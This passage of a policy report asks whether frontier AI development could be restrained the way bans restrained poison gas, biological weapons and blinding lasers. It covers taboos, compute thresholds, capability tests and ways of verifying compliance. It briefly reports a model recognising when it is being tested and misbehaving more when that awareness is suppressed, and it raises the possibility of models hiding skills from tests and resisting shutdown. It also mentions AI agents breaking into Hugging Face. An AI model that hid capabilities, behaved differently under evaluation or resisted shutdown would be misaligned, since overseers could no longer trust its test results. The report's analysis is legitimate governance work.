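The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can do it safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports it. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists early signers including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. That breadth could help a taboo form, because a rule only one party supports tends to lapse when the other party wins.

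But the prohibition has an end condition, unlike the ban on nerve gas, so this report counts it as a moratorium. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

Builders have also faced few consequences for signing. Elon Musk signed the institute's 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months, and launched his own, xAI, the same year. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for superintelligence to be prohibited on the same terms, and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads a superintelligence team at Microsoft, signed it. Suleyman says his team's version will stay under human control, so he may see no contradiction, and his colleagues don't seem to see one either. A biologist who signed a statement against cloning babies while running a cloning project would find it much harder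 to justify doing both to colleagues.

Campaigners avoid condemning AI itself. The organisers of the institute's advertising campaign call it "pro-human" and say they believe in progress and innovation, according to The National (2026). TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* reports that Tegmark told AFP that AI has "incredible opportunities" to help humanity flourish. This helps the coalition grow, since few people who use AI want to be told they are doing something wrong, but it leaves AI development in general respectable.

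The largest campaign by audience is Team Human, which YouTube creators joined in 2026. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* claims that the creators have more than 300 million subscribers in total, including the engineer Mark Rober's 83 million. Its statement calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) notes that the total is not a count of unique people or signatures. The campaign says it did not pay the creators to join, though the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that researches large-scale risks from AI, separately sponsors some videos on the subject.

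The creators' reasons vary. One cites the July attack on Hugging Face, another the environment, and a third misinformation. A petition can list many grievances, but having so many makes it harder to say which act is shameful, whereas opponents of gas could point to one thing that no decent army did.

Religious leaders can draw on older rules. Pope Leo XIV warned of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical, according to a headline cited in Ekō's campaign *Stop the Race to Replace Humans*. A Vatican note of January 2025 praised AI as a product of human creativity but called it idolatry to put a human creation in the place of God. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association signed the Pro-Human declaration. None of these positions condemns AI research itself. The idea of idolatry could support a taboo on superintelligence even if the machine were safe, but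 the history of IVF suggests that a religious objection may not reach far beyond believers.

### Researchers who resign

People who could build a technology and decline to are the best evidence of a taboo. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the people working on superintelligence think it may kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to The Straits Times, Evan Hubinger, another scientist at the company, put the chance of such an outcome within ten years at more than 10%. He stayed at Anthropic. In a profession with a taboo on the work, someone who held that view and stayed would have to justify it to colleagues. In AI, many colleagues think that staying to make the systems safer is the responsible choice.

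Earlier departures show the same pattern. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the same month and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build superintelligence safely. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and did not move to a rival. More than 1,300 AI company employees have signed a letter asking governments to make a slowdown possible, but signing did not require them to leave their jobs.

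Most of these people object to careless building. Amodei, whose company builds AI, also makes safety the condition. According to Common Dreams, he calls a pause undesirable, partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Some people, including Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, object to superintelligence at any speed, but he describes AI in general as vital for defence, science and the economy. Others, including some artists, oppose all AI, but few of them work in the profession that would have to refuse to build it.

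Resignations would matter only in very large numbers. The field employs tens of thousands of people with relevant skills, and the leading companies pay some of them millions of dollars a year. A thousand departures might slow one company for some months and remove many of its more cautious employees.

### Users and prestige

OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and 38% of employed respondents said they used chatbots at work. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans had used AI to research something they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points to 55%, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI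 Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

Use of AI and disapproval of it can grow together for a while. Gallup (2026) notes that Generation Z adults have become more negative about AI while adopting it, and in the ABC poll 65% of people under 30 called it bad for society. AI companies will want to hire these people in the next decade, so their distaste could matter more than older voters' does. It could also fade as they start jobs that depend on AI.

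AI developers also have satisfied customers, as IVF clinics did. A healthy IVF baby was direct evidence against the harm critics had predicted. A useful chatbot is little evidence that a much more capable successor would be safe, but people may find it reassuring anyway, and every release without a disaster makes the next one look more normal.

Inside the industry, building the most capable systems brings honour. Meta renamed its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, and other companies have formed teams with similar names (Fortune, 2025). Governments that break the taboo on poison gas deny it, whereas these companies openly name their teams after the goal that campaigners most fear. In December 2025 *Time* named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. A week later a Fox News poll found that 8 in 10 voters wanted a careful approach to AI (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go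 slow on AI development*).

Public opinion of AI also differs between the two leading countries. In an Ipsos survey quoted in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% of Americans. Some Chinese scientists have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, but if building frontier AI were thought shameful only in the United States, Chinese developers would not face that pressure.

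There is no strong taboo against building frontier AI. Superintelligence comes closer to having one, since most American voters in one poll opposed building it, but their opposition looks more like fear of an accident than a belief that building it is shameful.

### A narrower act

A taboo might attach more easily to one kind of act, and the strongest candidate is letting a machine decide to kill, because many people already reject that on principle. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, introduces a scale that measures this rejection separately from worries about how well the weapons would work. One item states that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a taboo on letting machines decide to kill would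 not stop companies from training any model they liked.

Another candidate is in the Pro-Human declaration, which Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* reproduces. The declaration says developers must not design AI systems to replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Unlike the demand on superintelligence, this rule has no condition that would lift it. Few customers want a system that resists being switched off, so developers would lose little by accepting that part. But developers seldom design a system to resist shutdown. The behaviour tends to emerge in training, and people are slower to shame a company for an accident than for something it intended. They would have to find it shameful to keep or release a system after tests had shown the behaviour.

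Autonomous self-improvement is harder to make shameful, because the companies expect so much from it. Amodei opposes letting it run without human involvement, but he has outlined rules that include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. Waiting periods suit hazardous work that people consider legitimate. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objects that such rules would let the industry get dangerously close to the line.

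A broader version would make it shameful to build anything whose makers believe it could kill everyone. Miotti quotes Vice President J. D. Vance appealing to something like this when he told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". The story of a man destroyed by his own creation is familiar enough to attach shame to superintelligence, as contempt for poison did to gas. This version is weak because it depends on the builders' beliefs. A developer could escape the charge by declaring a lower estimate of the risk, and the most candid companies would suffer most.

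AI Impacts would like people to think that building AI in violation of regulations is as villainous as building an unauthorised reactor. That would require regulations, and it is hard to draw the right boundaries for them because AI is so loosely defined. The group also doubts that researchers can make a subject taboo once many people have staked their careers on it, as they have on AI.

Prestigious work can become shameful, however. Fritz Haber, who directed Germany's poison gas programme in the First World War, received a Nobel Prize in 1919 for making ammonia from the air, and governments outlawed the use of gas in war six years later. By then the war was over and few people still made a living from gas, whereas AI developers have more customers every month.

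## Whether the line is clear and compliance can be checked

An actor that feels no shame may still hold back if it expects to be caught. That requires a rule everyone interprets the same way and a means of seeing who breaks it.

### Why "no gas" outlasts "some gas"

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War used no gas at all, rather than a little, because each side could recognise "no gas" as a rule without talking to the other. A rule allowing gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom that enemies cannot settle in the middle of a war.

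People also break graded rules by accident. Britain and Germany entered the Second World War hoping to spare each other's cities, and at first both bombed only military targets. Lamberth and Scharre recount that in August 1940, German crews who had flown off course bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. The rules for submarines failed because they required submarines to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking it, which exposed the submarines to attack by even lightly armed merchant ships.

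Several nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union worked even though they set complicated limits on the numbers and types of missiles. It helped that only two parties were involved and that the treaties limited what each could build in peacetime, not what it could do in battle. Each side could also count the other's missile silos by satellite, and in 1972 the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. A numerical limit can therefore last if outsiders can count what it limits. This matters for AI because most proposed limits are numerical.

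### When checking matters most

A treaty can do without inspectors if its members have little reason to cheat. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions have no formal inspections and rely on members to report what they destroy. States are more tempted by chemical and nuclear weapons and can build them in secret, so the treaties covering those weapons have inspectors.

Inspectors also have to detect a violation before it is complete. Suppose an inspection system has a 50% chance of detecting a secret programme within a year. Its chance of detecting one within three months, roughly the length of a large AI training run, is only about 16%, though it would be quite good at catching a weapons programme that takes a decade.

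### Blinding lasers

In 1995 the Chinese arms company Norinco was advertising a portable laser, the ZM-87, that it said could injure eyes at two to three kilometres. The US Army was developing an infantry laser that could also blind. Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned against such weapons, and in October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol banning them. The Pentagon cancelled its infantry laser that autumn.

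The protocol forbids armies to use or transfer lasers designed specifically to blind the naked eye permanently. It does not limit a laser's power or ban developing or making the weapon. Armies could keep the lasers that measure range, guide bombs and disable sensors, even if these sometimes blind somebody by accident. Without that exemption, the armies that depended on such equipment would probably have refused to sign. Defining the weapon by its purpose also meant negotiators did not have to predict how lasers would develop. The delegates who banned gas projectiles in 1899 had not foreseen that armies would release gas from cylinders instead.

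An inspector would find it hard to tell whether a laser was designed to blind, because one that dazzles at long range may blind at short range. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding some of its sailors with a military-grade laser. China said its crew had used a hand-held speed detector and a pointer. Even if the accusation was true, the ban on blinding laser weapons does not cover temporary blindness.

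The ban on blinding lasers has held without inspections since it came into force in 1998, and nobody has confirmed the use of a banned laser in war. Armies had little reason to cheat, since a rifle does the same job and the other side could have replied in kind. They would also have struggled to hide large-scale use, because army doctors would soon have seen many soldiers with burned retinas. Blinding lasers meet the condition because the protocol bans their use, which is visible, and does not restrict laboratory work, which nobody could see. Crootof thinks they are a poor precedent for autonomous weapons, which armies have many more reasons to want.

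### Biological weapons

The almost 190 members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb, so the line depends on purpose. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, had a veto.

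Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, to hide an expanded weapons programme. By some estimates, the programme employed up to about 60,000 people at its peak. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some respected American scientists found the story plausible.

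Western governments had suspected a violation for about ten years without being able to prove it. Then Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the secret programme, and President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Matthew Meselson and colleagues later mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had been on the day of the leak, and showed in 1994 that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

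Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who left for the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had given up its weapons in 1969 but could not prove it. Negotiators spent six years drafting an inspection system. The American government rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets and biodefence work. Inspections might well have missed a lot. In the 1990s, UN inspectors with unusually wide powers needed four years to get Iraq to admit it had produced biological weapons.

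Most members still seem to observe the Biological Weapons Convention. Germs are unreliable weapons that can infect the army using them, and few governments want to be known for spreading disease. The convention shows that a ban without verification can hold for states with little interest in cheating, but the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme, cheated for nearly twenty years. The American government still accuses Russia and North Korea of keeping biological weapons programmes. The convention only partly meets the condition of a clear line and checkable compliance, because stockpiling anthrax for war is plainly a breach but outsiders cannot reliably find the stockpile.

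### Training compute

Lamberth and Scharre point out that a ban on all AI would be as sweeping as nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". Proposals therefore limit something measurable, most often the compute used to train a model.

Of the lines proposed for frontier AI, the amount of computation used in training is the clearest. Under European Union law, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A developer knows the figure before training begins, and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run.

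But a given amount of compute can train a more capable model each year. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), Lennart Heim, Christoph Winter and their colleagues recommend using a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and having a way to update it. The table starts with a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today and assumes that the compute needed falls to a third each year, which is close to Epoch AI's past estimates. It also assumes a 100-day run on Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and drawing 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling.

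| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | About 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | About 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | About 360 | 0.5 megawatts |

If the regulator leaves the limit at 10²⁶ operations, the largest legal training run in two years will be equivalent to one of 9 × 10²⁶ operations today. If the regulator lowers the limit to keep up, within four years the rule will have to cover anyone with a few hundred old chips.

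METR found recent evidence of this problem when it studied Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A limit on how fast compute may grow would have missed the acceleration.

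### Capability tests

A limit could instead apply to what a model can do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified capability level. According to UA.News, Amodei prefers limits on capability to limits on compute and would let a government agency choose the thresholds. Capability limits address the danger directly, and more efficient algorithms do not weaken them.

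Testers can measure a capability only after the model exists, so a developer may cross the line before anyone knows. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, and a developer that wants to stay under a limit has a reason not to try hard.

The model may also behave differently during a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that in 2025 Anthropic's model showed that it recognised it was being tested in about 13% of one set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness, it misbehaved more in some cases, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier models. This affects tests of behaviour more than tests of skill, but a model that can recognise a test could in principle hide a skill too.

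### How much of the research AI does

Some campaigners and companies fear recursive self-improvement more than any particular skill, and want to limit how much AI research can be automated. A plan for pacing from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A developer that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources to other work.

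Anthropic already has a threshold of this kind in its safety policy, for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. After METR's study, METR's Ajeya Cotra judged that the company had already crossed it, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis later. The measurement is uncertain enough for both sides to argue their case. METR estimates overall that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, and calls that number very uncertain too. Anthropic's staff reported being up to 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

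Waiting periods avoid the need to measure a speed-up. Amodei has promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. He recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The number of days is precise, but somebody still has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research aims at capabilities, and a better debugging tool helps both safety and capability work. Häggström (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the period is far too short. If a runaway took six generations of models, as he supposes for argument's sake, the waiting periods would delay it by 12 weeks.

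### Perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common measure based on how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, its average loss over N tokens, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

A lower L means better predictions, and e^(−L) is the probability the model typically gives to the right token. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, L on the company's internal code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing important mathematical results. Those scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants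 developers to agree on a score that none will go below until they have better ways to monitor AI. He has not named the first limit or a date for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Pachocki concedes that the scores are hard to compare across laboratories, which use different test data, train on different mixtures of text, and build models that divide text into tokens differently. For example, one model might read a passage as 250 tokens with a loss of 0.8 each, and another might read it as 200 tokens with a loss of 0.9 each. The second has the worse score per token but predicts the passage better, because its total loss is 180 rather than 200. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text, to get bits per byte, corrects for the difference in tokens but not for the differences in data. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity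 As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft could report a comparable score, 0.819, only because it uses the same token system as OpenAI and OpenAI let it use the same test set.

Perplexity also doesn't capture the gains from training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though later training in reasoning made the models far more useful. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress. Because a developer could approach such a limit and then put its effort into later training, perplexity would work better alongside other tests, as OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes.

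### Finding the chips

OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that an international agency like the one for nuclear energy should inspect the largest AI projects, and that tracking compute and energy use could make this practical. Mauricio Baker and colleagues found in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually verify compliance by combining six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. Many of the devices did not exist yet or had not been tested against someone determined to cheat.

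Inspectors first need to know where the chips are. A few companies make nearly all of them, so a register of owners would be simple to start, but no international one exists. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Chips made by Huawei would need a Chinese register.

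With a complete register of chips, inspectors would need to check only a small sample. If a developer secretly uses 5% of its registered chips for forbidden training, inspectors who check 60 at random have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the chips used, whether the developer owns ten thousand or a million. The calculation fails if the forbidden run uses chips that are missing from the register.

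Large data centres are already hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates their power from satellite images of cooling equipment and from building permits. In April 2025 an environmental group flew a thermal camera over xAI's site in Memphis and found 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15. But a power reading shows only how much computing a site could do, and a building full of chips answering customers' questions may look much like one training a new model.

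Developers can also spread training over several smaller sites. Normally the chips in a run exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. With DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In small experiments this cut communication 500-fold with no loss of quality. A 40-megawatt run split among ten sites needs 4 megawatts at each, about as much as an ordinary commercial data centre. Epoch AI has estimated that the largest runs spread over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs, but that their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends held, they would catch up in about five years. A government with its own fast cables could reach frontier scale this way sooner.

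Spreading the work across sites takes just as many chips, so a register can still count them. Better algorithms reduce the number needed, and neither satellites nor registers can correct for that.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A chip's response time can help show where it is. A signal in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds, round trip, is at most 1,000 kilometres away. In 2025 Nvidia built optional software of this kind. The company has promised customers that its chips contain no "kill switch", and that summer Chinese regulators summoned it to explain suspected back doors. The episode shows how hard it would be to use American chips to verify a treaty with China.

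Recording what a chip computes is harder. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Developers would declare their training runs, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts to check that the fingerprints matched. The method exists mostly as designs and laboratory prototypes. A new chip takes two or three years to design, and existing chips would stay in use. But Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that Nvidia's installed computing power was growing about 2.3-fold a year, and at that rate today's chips would supply less than a fifth of the total in two years.

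The times in the table are rough estimates that assume the American and Chinese governments both want the system.

| Method | State in late 2026 | Time to build the rest | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Makers have sales records; no shared register | About a year | Smuggled and unregistered chips |
| Satellites and power use | Works for large sites | Little more to build | What the chips compute; small sites |
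| Location checks on chips | Optional software | One to two years | What the chips compute |
| Records of training on chips | Designs and prototypes | Four to six years | Older chips; tampering |
| Inspections between states | None | One to three years | Undeclared sites |
| Whistleblower protection | Laws in California and the EU | New laws elsewhere | Secrets in countries that punish informants |
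| Embedded evaluators | At work in Anthropic | Months for other willing companies | Whatever the company may withhold |

Whistleblowers exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, and they can reveal intentions that satellites cannot. But the programme stayed hidden for about fifteen years, and a secret training run would involve far fewer people.

### Evaluators inside the companies

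Amodei proposes to address the problem of trust by giving outsiders the access that employees have. Embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated practices, including during training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding architecture matters because much of the efficiency that weakens a compute limit comes from architectural changes. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less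 freedom, and those in the lowest of three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment but thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators the full access it promised. The companies also choose their own evaluators, though METR has still disagreed with one of them. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the case with some non-public information and found that the report did not adequately support this claim.

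Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than a lack of independence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied the risk of misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. But for the study of how fast Anthropic was developing AI, which was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

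Arms control has the same difficulty. Lamberth and Scharre cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the openness needed to prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses to a rival. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by examining confidential information and publishing only their conclusions, if everyone trusts them. American companies might accept METR's conclusions about one another, but the Chinese government has no reason to, and no Chinese evaluator works inside an American laboratory.

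A limit on training compute is fairly clear, since two honest inspectors would usually agree whether a run had passed 10²⁶ operations. Limits on capability, perplexity or AI's share of the research are less clear, because they depend on disputed tests, estimates or definitions. Outsiders can see the largest data centres but cannot tell what is being trained in them, and a hidden run could finish before anyone found it. Frontier AI therefore partly meets the condition if the line is compute, and does not meet it if the line is any of the others. Even a compute limit partly meets it only if regulators lower the limit about as fast as algorithms improve, which they can do only if developers let them see the algorithms.

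## How far the historical comparison can be trusted

The table scores seventeen historical cases and frontier AI on all six conditions. The scores describe each case in the year shown in brackets. For a refusal inside one country, only actors who could build the technology there count as capable. Several scores are close calls, and another author might put some of them one step higher or lower.

| Case | Few capable actors | Small forgone benefit | Visible, attributable harm | Substitute | Strong taboo | Clear, checkable line | Outcome |
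|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas (1993) | Not met | Partly | Met | Met | Met | Met | Held, with breaches |
| Biological weapons (1972) | Not met | Partly | Partly | Met | Met | Partly | Held by most; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Not met | Met | Met | Met | Partly | Met | Held |
| CFCs (1987) | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly | Not met | Met | Held, with some cheating |
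| Human cloning (1997) | Not met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partly | Held |
| Supersonic flight over the US (1973) | Met | Partly | Met | Met | Not met | Met | Held for 52 years |
| Nuclear power in Italy (1987) | Met | Partly | Met | Met | Partly | Met | Held |
| Solar geoengineering (2023) | Partly | Met | Not met | Partly | Partly | Partly | No country has tried it |
| Vaccine challenge trials (2020) | Not met | Partly | Met | Partly | Partly | Met | Rare since the 1970s |
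| Nuclear weapons (1970) | Partly | Not met | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Nine states have them |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Not met | Not met (met for most members) | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Most members stayed; five left |
| Leaded petrol (1980) | Partly | Partly | Met | Met | Not met | Met | Gone from roads by 2021 |
| Leaded petrol (1925) | Met | Partly | Not met | Partly | Not met | Met | Failed |
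| IVF (1971) | Not met | Partly | Not met | Not met | Partly | Partly | Failed |
| Carbon dioxide (1997) | Not met | Not met | Partly | Not met | Not met | Partly | Mostly failed |
| Heritable gene editing (2026) | Not met | Partly | Met | Met | Partly | Partly | Too early to say |
| Mirror bacteria (2026) | Partly | Met | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Too early to say |
| **Frontier AI (2026)** | Partly | Not met | Partly (not met for catastrophe) | Partly | Not met | Partly (compute limit only) | |

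The first twelve refusals lasted at least twenty years, if we count challenge trials, which researchers still ran occasionally. All twelve had at least a partial substitute and a line that was at least partly clear and checkable. In eleven, the harm was at least partly visible and traceable. Ten required the actors to give up only a small or moderate benefit. The states with the most to gain from the other two, nuclear weapons and mines, never gave them up.

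A refusal can last even if many actors could build the technology, or if there is no strong taboo against it. Six of the twelve refusals lasted although many actors could have built the technology, and nobody thought it shameful to make CFCs, leaded petrol or supersonic aircraft.

Two combinations of conditions recur. Governments ended CFCs, leaded petrol, Italian nuclear power and overland supersonic flight when the harm was traceable, compliance was easy to check and there was at least a partial substitute. For poison gas, biological weapons and human cloning, a strong taboo and a good substitute seem to have been enough, even though many actors had the capability.

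Every lasting refusal fully met at least one condition. Frontier AI fully meets none, and the only other cases in the table that fully meet none are IVF and carbon dioxide, where restraint failed or mostly failed. This contrast depends on counting companies as the actors, because AI arguably meets the first condition if governments are counted instead. Nuclear weapons and carbon dioxide are the cases most like AI, and each has the same score as AI on four of the six conditions.

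### Cases that nobody counted

AI Impacts looked for possible refusals by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then chose promising ones as its cases. This is a good way to learn how refusals happen, but it reveals little about what causes them, because it leaves out technologies that met the same conditions and went ahead anyway. Cars and cigarettes, for example, were widely adopted even though they do visible harm that investigators can trace.

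Suppose society refuses 5% of new technologies. Ten of the twelve lasting refusals, or 83%, fully met the condition of visible, attributable harm. If 60% of the technologies that people kept using also meet it, then finding such harm in a new technology raises its chance of refusal only from 5% to about 7%. If only 10% do, the chance rises to about 30%. Nobody has counted how many of the technologies that people kept using meet the condition. The three failures in the table can't be used to estimate that share, because each is there to illustrate a particular condition.

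Maas also points out that some unbuilt proposals may have left no clear record. His list of possible cases of delay, restraint and abandonment has grown to about 160, though he says many need much more investigation. AI Impacts has investigated three cases and lists eleven more that it has not. Restraint may therefore be more common than the well-known cases suggest.

Secret breaches bias the record the other way, by making failed refusals look successful. In 1985 this table would have shown the ban on biological weapons as a success, because the Soviet programme was still hidden. Some refusals that look intact today may also have failed.

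### Hindsight about benefits

A refused technology's benefits tend to look smaller afterwards, because nobody finds out what it could have done. Dave Karpf, who writes about the history of technology and the media, recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that between 1997 and 2002 the magazine *WIRED* routinely presented human cloning as the future. In one *WIRED* essay, Microsoft's chief technology officer compared fear of clones to racism. Nuclear power raised similar expectations. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that it would supply 56% of American electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s.

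People who expected that much would have rated the forgone benefit of these technologies as large. Cloning scores better in the table partly because enthusiasm for it has faded, while AI's promoters are still making forecasts. The comparison probably makes AI look harder to refuse than the earlier technologies looked at the time, although AI's revenue is already much larger than cloning's ever was.

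The same problem affects the scores for substitutes. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argues that governments can restrain a technology only if something else works about as well for nearly the same price. On this view, governments could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, and failed to get rid of nuclear weapons because nothing replaces them. Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, replies in *Technocalvinism* that this position is unfalsifiable, because its supporters can always say that any technology left unbuilt was not decisively useful.

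The table partly supports Mechanize, since no refusal lasted without at least a partial substitute. But the substitutes for CFCs were neither ready nor cheap in 1987. Drago gives the example of renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. People can develop a substitute because they want to stop using something, so the lack of one today doesn't settle whether a refusal can last.

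Judgements about past caution also depend on when people make them. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models how people learn about a dangerous technology, partly by using it and partly by waiting. Looking back from June 2026, it calls the 2023 letter asking for a pause premature, because more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack did limited damage and does not prove the letter right, but it weakens the part of the argument that relies on the absence of significant harm.

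### Why people stopped

Maas's list includes early electric cars, which in the 1900s sold as well in America as petrol cars. In Verfassungsblog, he attributes their decline to a culture that saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. A commenter found this implausible and blamed weak batteries, noting that the energy batteries could store per kilogram rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020. Another answered that the two explanations overlap, since buyers thought electric cars were feminine partly because they made shorter trips and didn't need cranking by hand. On either explanation, electric cars don't count as a refusal, because nobody gave them up for being harmful.

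Five cases in the table are open to the same doubt. Armies may have given up poison gas, biological weapons and blinding lasers mostly because these weapons were not very useful or because they feared reprisal. Few people wanted to clone a child, and Boeing found no private money for a supersonic airliner once Congress stopped paying for it. Without these five, seven lasting refusals remain. All three cases with a strong taboo are among the five doubtful ones, so there is little evidence that shame alone can keep people from something they badly want.

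### Conditions that a refusal creates

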